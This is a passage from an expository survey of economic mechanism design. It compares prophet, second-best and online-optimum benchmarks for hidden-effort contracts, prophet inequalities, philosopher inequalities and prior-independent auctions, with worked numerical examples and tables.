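Let fᵢ(T) be worker i's marginal contribution, the amount by which f(T) would fall if only i stopped working. With a share αᵢ, the worker gains αᵢfᵢ(T) from effort and bears the cost cᵢ, so the smallest share that makes effort worthwhile is cᵢ/fᵢ(T). An employer who pays these shares keeps, on average,

g(T) = (1 − Σ cᵢ/fᵢ(T)) f(T),

where the sum runs over the team. The benchmark is the expected maximum of g(T) over all teams of available workers. Because this prophet cannot see effort, the benchmark is S, not P.

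Suppose two workers are always available. They add 0.5 and 0.4 to the probability of success, regardless of who else works, and their efforts cost 0.1 and 0.08. Each needs a 0.2 share of the reward to be willing to work. The employer does best by hiring both, and keeps 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the employer could see effort and buy it at cost, it would keep 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72.

| | Cost of effort | Share | Expected pay | Worker's gain |
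|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Worker 2 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The difference of 0.18 goes to the workers. Worker 1's share would pay 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 even if worker 1 did nothing, because the other worker might succeed alone. So a contract that induces effort has to leave worker 1 at least that much. An employer could recover the 0.18 by charging the workers 0.08 and 0.10 to join, but in this model workers cannot pay the employer.

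Here O = S = 0.54 and A = P = 0.72. The best online employer achieves a ratio of 0.75 to P, even though there is no online uncertainty. The ratio can be much lower. If each of ten workers adds 0.1 to the probability of success at a cost of 0.05, each needs half of the reward. The employer can profitably hire only one and keeps 0.05, while P is 0.5. With n such workers, S/P is 1/n, so no contract can guarantee a constant fraction of P, even when everyone is present.

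Hiring a single worker causes no such loss, because the employer keeps (1 − c/f)f = f − c, the same as if it bought effort at cost. Under unit-demand rewards, f(T) is the largest individual fᵢ in the team, so the employer never needs a second worker and S = P. The problem becomes the single-item prophet inequality with values fᵢ − cᵢ, and the best guarantee is again one half.

### Additive rewards

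With additive rewards, each worker contributes the same amount whatever the others do. An employer who could buy effort at cost would hire every worker whose contribution exceeded the cost. Later arrivals would not affect these decisions, so A = P.

When effort is hidden, the hiring decisions affect one another because all the workers' shares come out of one reward. Dütting and colleagues show this with an example in which four workers arrive in order. The example uses a large number M, and its rewards can be rescaled to fit between 0 and 1.

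| Worker | Probability available | Contribution | Share needed | Average profit if hired alone, large M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/M | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/M | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | M | 1 − 1/M | 1 |
| 4 | 1/M | M² | 1 − 1/M | 1 |

Workers 3 and 4 each need almost the whole reward, so the employer can't afford either one after promising worker 1 even a small share, 2/M. The employer can hire worker 1 and hope for worker 2, hire worker 3, or wait for worker 4. Each plan yields 1 on average. The prophet hires worker 4 if available, otherwise workers 1 and 2 if worker 2 is available, and otherwise worker 3. This yields 1 + 5/4 = 9/4 on average.

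The best online contract therefore earns 4/9 of what the incentive-bound prophet earns in this market, which is below the guarantee of one half for selling items. Buying effort at cost would yield 3, so S/P is 3/4 and O/S is 4/9. On the other route, A/P is 1 and O/A is 1/3. Comparison with the incentive-bound prophet attributes the factor of 4/9 to not knowing who will come, but the employer would lose nothing from not knowing this if effort could be observed.

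Lavi, Shachnai and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Online Contract Design*, let the employer dismiss workers before setting the final contracts. The employer has no arrival probabilities and does not know when arrivals will stop. With additive rewards, their policy guarantees half of what the best contract in hindsight would earn, and no deterministic policy can guarantee more. In the worst case, then, being able to dismiss workers helps the employer more than knowing the probabilities that they will arrive.

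### A constant guarantee for submodular rewards

For submodular rewards, where a worker adds less to a larger team, Dütting and colleagues guarantee 1/174 of the incentive-bound prophet's result if everybody's effort has a positive cost, and 1/348 otherwise. The guarantee holds even if the order of arrival is unknown. Additive rewards are also submodular, so the best constant for submodular rewards is between 1/174 and 4/9.

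The policy randomly either hires one worker, using the usual threshold, or builds a team whose shares add up to at most half of the reward. For any set of available workers, either the best single worker or the best such team earns at least a third of the maximum of g.

The harder case is a team in which no individual matters much. Let ν be the average reward from the best team of minor workers that the employer could motivate with half of the reward. When a minor worker with cost c arrives and would add m to the reward of those already hired, the employer does the following:

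1. Hire the worker only if m is at least √(4cν/5) and the hired team's reward would stay at or below ν/5.
2. Offer a share of 2c/m, twice what the worker would need if everyone hired so far made an effort.

The condition on m means that c is at most 5m²/(4ν), so the share is at most 5m/(2ν). The contributions m add up to the reward of the whole hired team, which is at most ν/5, so the shares add up to at most 1/2.

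Some of these workers may later stop making an effort because others have made their work less useful, and the employer cannot dismiss anybody. But a worker with a double share shirks only if their contribution to those still working has fallen below m/2. Together, the shirkers would add less than half of the hired team's reward, so the others still produce at least half of it.

### What deciding on the spot adds

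In a stricter version of the model, each worker decides immediately after seeing the offer whether to make an effort. Dütting and colleagues call a policy safe if each worker it hires will still find effort worthwhile alongside the rest of the team. Under a safe policy with submodular rewards and positive costs, effort is a hired worker's best choice whatever the others do.

Suppose success is worth 10,000 and only the strongest worker's contribution counts. Worker 1 is always available, succeeds 1% of the time and has a cost of 1. Worker 2 has a 1% chance of arriving later, always succeeds and has a cost of 100. Either worker, if hired alone, needs a 1% share of the value of success to cover their cost. A safe employer can hire worker 1 or wait for worker 2, and either choice yields an average profit of 99.

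If the workers decide at the end, the employer can promise worker 1 the 1% and offer worker 2, if one appears, about 2%. Worker 2 then does the job, and worker 1 collects 100 without working. The employer averages 195, compared with the prophet's 197. Under the safe policy, the employer earns only half as much as the prophet.

The advantage of deciding at the end disappears when workers need large shares. If two workers each needed half of the reward, hiring both would leave the employer with nothing. This is why the worst-case guarantee for unit-demand rewards is one half under either timing.

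For submodular rewards in general, safe policies cannot guarantee any constant fraction. Suppose salespeople are arranged in a tree with h levels, from single districts up to the whole country, and each covers all the districts below them. Effort costs almost nothing, and each salesperson is available with probability 1/(2h). If the employer makes decisions at the end, it can offer everyone a tiny share. Salespeople whose districts are already covered by an available superior will do nothing, but the team will still cover at least 39% of the districts on average.

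An employer who must decide on the spot and hires somebody for one district can no longer hire anyone for the surrounding region, because that would make the first person's effort worthless. The best safe policy covers only a fraction of order (log h)/h. With n salespeople and a suitably shaped tree, this limits the guarantee to order (log log n)²/log n, even if the salespeople arrive in random order.

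The employer would lose nothing by deciding on the spot if they knew who was available. The best contract would then hire only people who will work, and it would already be safe, so S would be the same under both timings. The extra loss arises because the employer must protect each worker's contribution from later hires without knowing who those hires will be.

### XOS rewards

For online contracts, unlike item sales, XOS rewards rule out any constant guarantee, even when workers decide at the end.

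The example that proves this divides n workers into √n groups of √n. Each worker is available with probability 1/√n, and the reward is the largest number of people working in any one group. With a million workers, each of the 1,000 groups has one available worker on average, but the largest turnout averages about 5.5. The prophet hires from the group with that turnout. Dütting and colleagues set the cost of effort so that each worker needs about 1/11 of the reward, which means an online employer can profitably hire no more than ten people. The online employer also has to commit before seeing a group's full turnout. Ten hires can cover at most ten groups, and the largest turnout among ten groups averages only about 2.7. A safe employer has to stay with one group, because people hired from a group with a smaller turnout would add nothing to the reward.

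For large n, the prophet's result is of order log n/log log n and the best online employer's is of order log log n/log log log n. A safe employer's result stays below a constant. The ratio of the best online result to the prophet's is therefore of order (log log n)²/(log n × log log log n). This is a stronger limit than the paper's headline bound, which is of order log log log n/log log n.

| Rewards | Decisions at the end | Decisions on the spot |
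|---|---|---|
| Unit-demand | 1/2, best possible | 1/2, best possible |
| Additive | between 1/20 and 4/9 | between 1/20 and 4/9 |
| Submodular | between 1/174 and 4/9 | no constant |
| XOS | no constant | no constant |

Timing makes no difference with additive rewards, since later hires never change a worker's contribution.

### A clairvoyant who sees ability

Costs are public in these models but private in *Matching Tasks to Agents* (Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2026). An employer assigns one task to one of N candidates, all present from the start. Each candidate has one of K types, which determines the probability of success p and the cost of effort c. The employer sees neither the type nor the effort.

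They compare the best truthful mechanism with a clairvoyant who sees every type but must still induce effort. The clairvoyant pays the chosen candidate c/p on success, keeping p − c on average. Hidden effort causes no loss with a single worker, so this benchmark equals P. Their "price of incentive compatibility", converted to a ratio, is S/P and measures only the loss from private types.

S/P is always at least 1/(NK). The clairvoyant's profit is at most the sum of NK contributions, one for each type of each candidate. The employer can secure the largest of these by offering that candidate the payment that suits that type.

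No much better guarantee exists. With one candidate and four types, their worst-case construction gives these figures:

| Type's probability | Success probability p | Cost c | Clairvoyant's profit from this type | Employer's total profit from paying c/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7/14 | 1/7 | 0 | 2/28 | 1/14 |
| 1/14 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/28 | 1/14 |
| 2/14 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/28 | 1/14 |
| 4/14 | 1 | 7/8 | 1/28 | 1/14 |

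Every payment yields the same profit, as every price does with an equal-revenue buyer. A higher payment attracts types with higher costs but overpays those with lower costs, and the two effects cancel. The employer earns 40% of the clairvoyant's profit in this example, and a fraction 2/(K + 1) of it with K types. With N candidates, the construction lowers the ratio to at most 8/(NK), because the clairvoyant can search all of them for a rare capable one.

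### An event that pays for itself

In *Optimally Curating an Event* (Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark depends on what the designer knows. An organiser wants to maximise the quality of a conference, and can pay speakers no more than the sponsors contribute. Speakers improve the conference but have private costs, while sponsors have private values for taking part but may make it worse.

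When the organiser knows the distributions, Hajiaghayi and colleagues use S. For additive quality and regular distributions, they find the optimal truthful mechanism exactly, with a budget that balances on average. The mechanism values each unit of money at λ units of quality. It admits a speaker if the added quality is at least λ times the speaker's virtual cost, and admits a sponsor if λ times the sponsor's virtual value is at least the loss in quality the sponsor causes.

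Suppose there is one speaker, who adds 1 to quality, and one harmless sponsor. The speaker's cost and the sponsor's value are both uniform between 0 and 1. An organiser who sees both numbers can always invite the speaker, because the average value and cost are both 1/2, so P = 1. A truthful mechanism raises at most 1/4 on average from the sponsor, by charging 1/2. This is just enough to offer the speaker 1/2, which the speaker accepts half the time, so S = 1/2. The optimal mechanism scores 100% against S and 50% against P.

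For submodular quality, where each additional speaker adds less and each additional sponsor does more harm, posted prices guarantee nearly 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of S. This figure does not include the loss already caused by private information.

When the distributions are unknown, the benchmark becomes P, the best result for an organiser who sees every cost and value. No mechanism can guarantee a constant fraction of P in general. A truthful mechanism may be unable to recruit a single valuable but expensive speaker, even though the organiser who sees everything could afford the fee. Hajiaghayi and colleagues therefore assume a large market, in which no sponsor's value exceeds M times the sponsors' average and no speaker's cost exceeds M times the sponsors' total value divided by the number of speakers. For M = 2 and very many participants, their bound is about 7% of P. That figure also includes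 the loss from private information and unknown distributions, so comparing it with the 63% would not show which mechanism is better.

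## Which benchmark measures which loss

In a single market, changing the benchmark cannot change which of two mechanisms looks better, because dividing both results by the same number, whether P or S, preserves their order.

Most theorems give a mechanism's lowest ratio to the benchmark over a class of markets, and which market gives the lowest ratio depends on the benchmark. If no mechanism can come near the benchmark in one market, that market may determine every mechanism's lowest ratio, even if the mechanisms perform very differently in other markets.

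### Two pricing rules with the same score

Suppose a class contains two markets. Market 1 has one equal-revenue buyer, whose value lies between 1 and e⁹ (about 8,100). Market 2 has two buyers with values uniform between 0 and 1. Rule X posts the best online prices in each market. Rule Y posts the price that each buyer would accept with probability 0.9, which is 1.11 in market 1 and 0.1 in market 2.

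Both rules earn 1 in market 1, where every price from 1 to e⁹ earns the same. In market 2, X earns 25/64, or 0.391. Y sells unless both values are below 0.1, so it earns 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099.

| Benchmark | X in market 1 | X in market 2 | X, worst case | Y in market 1 | Y in market 2 | Y, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| A | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
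| S | 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| O | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Measured against P, both rules score 0.1. Their worst case is market 1, where the prophet earns 10 and no truthful mechanism earns more than 1. The online optimum has the same defect as a revenue benchmark, since a decider who sees the buyer's value also earns 10. Measured against S, the worst case is market 2, and X scores four times as high as Y.

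If X gave the item away 5% of the time in market 1, its worst ratio to P would fall to 0.095 and Y would rank higher, even though Y earns a quarter as much as X in market 2. Measuring the shortfall from P as an amount instead of a ratio doesn't help, because both rules fall 9 short in market 1. The largest shortfall from S, however, is 0.03 for X and 0.32 for Y.

*Benchmark Design and Prior-independent Optimization* describes a similar failure with two auctions for a digital good, such as a film download, that a seller can supply to everybody at no cost. Suppose values range from 1 to 1,024. The first auction picks one of the 11 powers of two in that range at random and charges everybody that price, so a buyer pays between 4.5% and 18% of their value on average. The second splits the buyers into two random groups and offers each group the price that would have earned the most from the other.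 If a thousand buyers all value the film at 1,024, the first auction collects 18% of the total value on average and the second collects all of it.

The prophet's revenue is the sum of all the values. With equal-revenue buyers, no truthful auction can collect more than about 13% of this sum on average, so in the worst case even the best auction does not do much better than the random price. A lower benchmark, the most that one price could raise while selling to at least two buyers, separates the random price from the split. The split guarantees a constant fraction of this benchmark, but the fraction that the random price guarantees shrinks as the range of values grows.

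The alternative to lowering the benchmark is to narrow the class of markets. If the class contained only market 2, X would rank far above Y under P. Banerjee and colleagues keep the prophet benchmark but narrow the class by requiring a list of prizes to be difficult at two turnout rates.

### Changing one thing at a time

*Benchmark Design and Prior-independent Optimization* also explains why a benchmark that works for online algorithms can fail for mechanisms. For many problems, good online algorithms come reasonably close to the optimum with foresight, even though they don't know the future. Truthful mechanisms are instead limited by incentives, and the optimum without incentives is "rarely an interesting benchmark" because no mechanism gets a good ratio against it. This fits revenue well but is too broad for welfare, since a second-price auction achieves the prophet's welfare when everyone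 is present.

A comparison is more informative when it changes only one condition. As in bilateral trade, Hartline does this by comparing the second best with mechanisms designed without knowledge of the distribution of values. He treats the gap between the second best and the first best as a separate question.

For example, with two uniform buyers, a second-price auction without a minimum price earns 80% of S, and the seller loses the other 20% by not knowing the distribution. The same auction earns only 50% of P, but that shortfall also includes revenue that no truthful auction could have collected.

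For n buyers whose values follow the same regular distribution, the second-price auction earns at least a 1 − 1/n fraction of S. The proof uses Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer's theorem that adding one buyer raises revenue at least as much as setting the best minimum price. No such guarantee is possible against P, because equal-revenue distributions are regular.

| Benchmark | What it keeps from the seller's problem | What it adds | Loss it can isolate |
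|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet, P | Limited supply | Knowledge of all values, no incentive constraints | None, it combines them |
| Second best, S | Private values | Everyone present at once | Arrival in sequence |
| Online optimum, A | Arrival in sequence | Visible values, unlimited computing time | Private values or limited computing time |
| Best online rule that knows the order | Arrival in sequence, visible values | Knowledge of the order | Unknown order |
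| Best mechanism for the true distribution | Private values | Knowledge of the distribution | Unknown distribution |

These benchmarks isolate a loss only if the mechanism is otherwise as good as possible.

The second best also has drawbacks. When the goal is revenue from several items, researchers often don't know the best truthful mechanism, so they compare prices with an upper bound on its revenue. S also depends on the conditions a mechanism must meet. In bilateral trade, it is at least half of P under Bayesian truthfulness but can be a vanishing fraction of P under the strict version. P is the same under both, and computing it requires only the maximum for each list of values.

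A mechanism that achieves αP also achieves at least αS, αA and αO, because none of these benchmarks exceeds P. A guarantee against S, A or O does not imply the same guarantee against P, and an impossibility result for P does not carry over to the other benchmarks. Even if no mechanism can achieve more than a tenth of P, some mechanism might still achieve all of S, as X almost does in the two markets above.

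### Fixed prices against the online optimum

When one item is sold to maximize welfare, the online optimum can separate the loss due to a fixed price from the loss due to not knowing the future, because it also faces buyers in sequence. The prophet benchmark doesn't separate these losses in the worst case. A fixed price can guarantee half of the prophet's expected welfare, and even the best changing prices can't guarantee more, because a later buyer may have a small chance of a very high value.

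A single fixed price has the same best possible guarantee, one half, against the online optimum as against the prophet, even though the online optimum lacks foresight. Rad Niazadeh, Amin Saberi and Ali Shameli showed that this holds even if the seller knows the order of arrival, as Ezra, Feldman and colleagues report in *Who is Next in Line?* (2022). The earlier sale to fifty buyers with values of 1 or 100 comes close to this limit, since the best fixed price averages about 1.02 while the online optimum equals the prophet's 1.99.

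When the order is known, the best changing prices achieve all of A, the online optimum, so guarantees against A distinguish them from a fixed price. Guarantees against P, the prophet benchmark, don't, so a seller who looked only at those would find no reason to let the price change.

### Not knowing who comes next

A seller may know every buyer's distribution but not the order in which they will arrive. Ezra and colleagues measure the resulting loss with the order-competitive ratio, which divides the expected result of a rule that doesn't know the order by that of the best online rule that does. A rule's ratio is the lowest value of this fraction over all arrival orders.

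Suppose a seller faces a series of buyers whose values are certain and fall in tiny steps from 1.618 to 1. One more buyer, who could arrive at any point, has a value of 1/ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise.

- If the seller accepts a certain value x, the long shot might have been next, followed by a buyer worth almost x. A seller who knew this would have waited and averaged about 1 + x. The ratio is x/(1 + x), which is at most 0.618.
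- If the seller refuses every certain value above 1, the long shot may come last. The seller then averages 1, while a seller who knew the order would have taken 1.618 at the start. The ratio is again 0.618.

No deterministic rule can guarantee more than 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Ezra and colleagues found a rule that achieves this. Before each arrival, it computes two thresholds from the distributions of the buyers still to come and uses the higher one. One is 0.618 times the expected highest value among those buyers, an estimate of what a seller could get on average in a favourable order. The other is a similar estimate for an unfavourable order. Because the threshold does not depend on the current buyer's value, the seller can post it as a price.

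They also consider a seller who wants the best chance of picking the highest value, whatever its size. The prophet always succeeds at this.

| Goal | Fixed threshold, against the prophet | Changing thresholds, against the prophet | Fixed threshold, against the best rule that knows the order | Changing thresholds, against the best rule that knows the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.618 |
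| Best chance of the highest value | 0.368 | 0.368 | at most 0.646 | 0.806 |

The last column covers deterministic rules. Measured against the prophet, changing thresholds have no advantage for either goal, and picking the highest value looks like the harder task. Measured against the best rule that is given the order, changing thresholds do better for both goals, and the loss from not having the order is smaller when the goal is to pick the highest value.

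Drawing a target at random helps further. Chen, Sun and Tang (2024) use this method in *Setting Targets is All You Need* to guarantee 0.732 for expected value, and they prove that no rule can guarantee more than 0.829.

However, this benchmark is harder to work with. The seller can compute P, a single number, before the sale. The best result for a seller who knows the order depends on that order, so the actual seller needs a rule that does well against a target revealed only as buyers arrive.

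### Philosopher inequalities

With several items, even a decider who sees every value on arrival may not be able to compute the best rule in time. Philosopher inequalities bound how far a fast algorithm falls short of A, the result of a "philosopher" with no foresight but unlimited computing time.

The main test case is matching, where each arriving buyer takes at most one item. Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues showed that coming within some fixed percentage of A is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. They also found a fast algorithm that guarantees 0.51 of A, just above the limit of one half against the prophet. Later work raised this guarantee to 0.526, then 0.632, then 0.652, and *New Philosopher Inequalities for Online Bayesian Matching, via Pivotal Sampling* reached 0.678 in 2024. *The Keychain Problem* (2025)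 still gives 0.678 as the best known guarantee, and proves a guarantee of 1 − 1/e for a variant that the earlier result does not cover.

These algorithms start from an upper bound on A that excludes foresight. In the sale with a sure value of 1 followed by a long shot, let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities of selling to the first and second buyers. If a plan only has to satisfy x₂ ≤ ε and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, it can set x₁ = 1 − ε and x₂ = ε, which yields 2 − ε, the prophet's result. But an online seller decides about the first buyer before learning the second buyer's value. The item therefore remains with probability 1 − x₁ whatever that value turns out to be, and

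x₂ ≤ ε(1 − x₁).

The plan's value, x₁ + x₂/ε, is now at most x₁ + (1 − x₁) = 1, which is exactly A.

For many items, a linear program with one such constraint for each item-buyer pair gives an upper bound on A. The algorithm follows the program's solution by drawing a random shortlist of unsold items for each arriving buyer, who receives the most valuable item on it. If each of n items made the list independently with probability 1/n, the list would be empty about 37% of the time, so independent draws guarantee only 1 − 1/e. The 0.678 algorithm correlates the draws to make an empty list less likely.

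It also has a truthful version, because the conversion by Banihashem and colleagues turns it into prices that a seller can compute quickly, with the same guarantee. The shortfall from 1 therefore comes from limited computing time and loose analysis, not from private values.

A guarantee of 0.678 of A does not imply the 0.5 of P that item prices guarantee, or vice versa, even though 0.678 is the larger number. Item prices that achieve half of P also achieve at least half of A. Since A can be as low as half of P, a guarantee of 0.678 of A by itself ensures only 0.339 of P.

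*Combinatorial Philosopher Inequalities* extends the approach to buyers with submodular valuations and shows that a fast algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of A above one half. If the standard algorithm achieves only about half, the market for each item must look like the sale with the long shot, where half of the benchmark comes from rare, very high values. Sales at these values use up almost no stock, so the algorithm can give each buyer two chances at them for a random half of the items and sell the other half in the usual way. For XOS buyers, the linear program's bound can be about twice what any online rule achieves, so proving a guarantee above one half would require a tighter bound on A. Such a guarantee may still exist.

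### When waiting also teaches

Fast algorithms can sometimes come as close to A as desired. If buyers arrive in random order, the best threshold depends on which buyers remain, and the number of possible sets of remaining buyers grows exponentially with the number of buyers. *Prophet Secretary Against the Online Optimal* (Dütting, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2023) sorts similar buyers into a small number of types and tracks only how many of each type remain. For any fixed accuracy, the resulting rule runs in polynomial time and comes that close to A. No rule in this setting can guarantee more than about 0.725 of the prophet's value. Dütting and colleagues point out that comparison with A measures the loss from limited computing, not the loss from having to decide online.

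The two losses can differ enormously. In AmaniHamedani, Aouad and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimal Stopping*, the decider doesn't know which of K possible worlds produces the offers, but learns about it from the offers themselves. One of their examples has three offers and a small number ε:

- In the ordinary world, each offer is worth 1/ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise.
- In the rare world, which has probability ε², each offer is worth 1/ε³ with probability ε and 1/ε otherwise.

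An offer of 0 proves that the world is ordinary, so the decider should accept the next offer of 1/ε. If the first offer is 1/ε, the decider should refuse it, because the world may be the rare one and an offer of 1/ε³ may follow. As ε goes to zero, this policy's average approaches 5, compared with 4 for the best rule that ignores past offers and 6 for the prophet. The gap between 4 and 5 is the loss from not learning, and the gap between 5 and 6 is the loss from not knowing the future, which even the best learner incurs. The rule that ignores past offers scores 0.67 against P, which reflects both losses, and 0.8 against A, which reflects only its failure to learn.

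For any required accuracy, AmaniHamedani and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves nearly all of A, with a running time that is polynomial or only slightly longer. The best guarantees against P are much lower:

| Offers, once the world is known | Best possible guarantee against P |
|---|---|
| Independent, one common distribution | tends to 1/e as K grows |
| Independent, different distributions | between 1/(2K) and 1/K |
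| Correlated | 1/n for n offers |

With ten worlds and different distributions, a rule may achieve nearly all of A but at most a tenth of P. A ratio near 1 against A shows that the rule is good, but the loss from deciding online may still be large.

The method still uses the prophet's expected result, updated after each offer, as its initial upper bound on what anyone can achieve. The algorithm starts with a simple rule that guarantees a fraction α of P. It then randomly either follows that rule or accepts the first offer that is large enough relative to the bound. This raises the guarantee against A to 1/(1 + ln(1/α)). It then tightens the bound and repeats the step. Starting from 1/e, the guarantee rises to 0.5, then 0.59, then 0.66, and eventually as close to 1 as desired.

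### Benchmarks for unknown distributions

If the seller doesn't know the probabilities of the possible distributions either, A and S are still well defined, but only for an opponent who knows the true distribution. Hartline, Johnsen and Shah use such an opponent for online problems in *Prior-Independent and Subgame Optimal Online Algorithms*. Suppose someone will ski on whichever of the next three days have good weather, and each day has good weather with probability 1/2. Renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs 2. A prophet, who knows the weather in advance, would pay 1.375 on average. Someone who knows only the probability does best by always renting, which costs 1.5 on average. A skier who always rents without knowing the probability therefore pays 9% more than the prophet, but none of that extra cost comes from not knowing the distribution.

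Another approach is to choose a benchmark that depends only on the actual values. *Benchmark Design and Prior-independent Optimization* requires the benchmark's average to be at least the best truthful mechanism's average result for every distribution in the class. A mechanism that achieves a fraction ρ of the benchmark on every list of values then also achieves, on average, at least a fraction ρ of the best truthful mechanism's result for each of those distributions. Among the benchmarks that meet this requirement, the paper selects the one against which some mechanism can guarantee the highest fraction.

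The paper proves that finding the ideal benchmark requires first finding the ideal mechanism, which was the original problem. Let M be the mechanism with the best guarantee against S over all distributions in the class, and let ρ be that guarantee. The ideal benchmark is M's result on each list of values, divided by ρ. Its average is at least S for every distribution, and M achieves exactly ρ of it on every list. No acceptable benchmark allows a higher fraction, because a mechanism that achieved one would have a better guarantee against S than M does.

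Nobody has found the auction that guarantees the largest share of S, even for two buyers with the same regular distribution. The paper's candidate runs a second-price auction about 81% of the time and otherwise offers the higher bidder the item at about 2.45 times the other bid, which guarantees 0.524 of S. Hartline's 2026 review reports that Jerry Anunrojwong found a flaw in the proof that this auction is optimal. The candidate is the best auction that sells only to the higher bidder, but Anunrojwong's auction guarantees 0.525 by sometimes selling to the lower one. No auction can guarantee more than 0.556.

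The tightest benchmark can also favour a rule that performs poorly when its assumptions fail. Suppose someone chooses between two advisers each day and earns 1 if that adviser is right. If each adviser has a fixed chance of being right, independently each day, the best rule without knowing these chances is to follow whoever has been right more often so far. The ideal benchmark is therefore based on this rule's performance. But if the advisers take turns being right for 1,000 days, the rule picks at random on odd days and wrongly on even days, earning 250 in total on average. Always following the same adviser would earn 500. Algorithms designed for the looser benchmark of the best single adviser in hindsight stay close to 500, since their shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of days.
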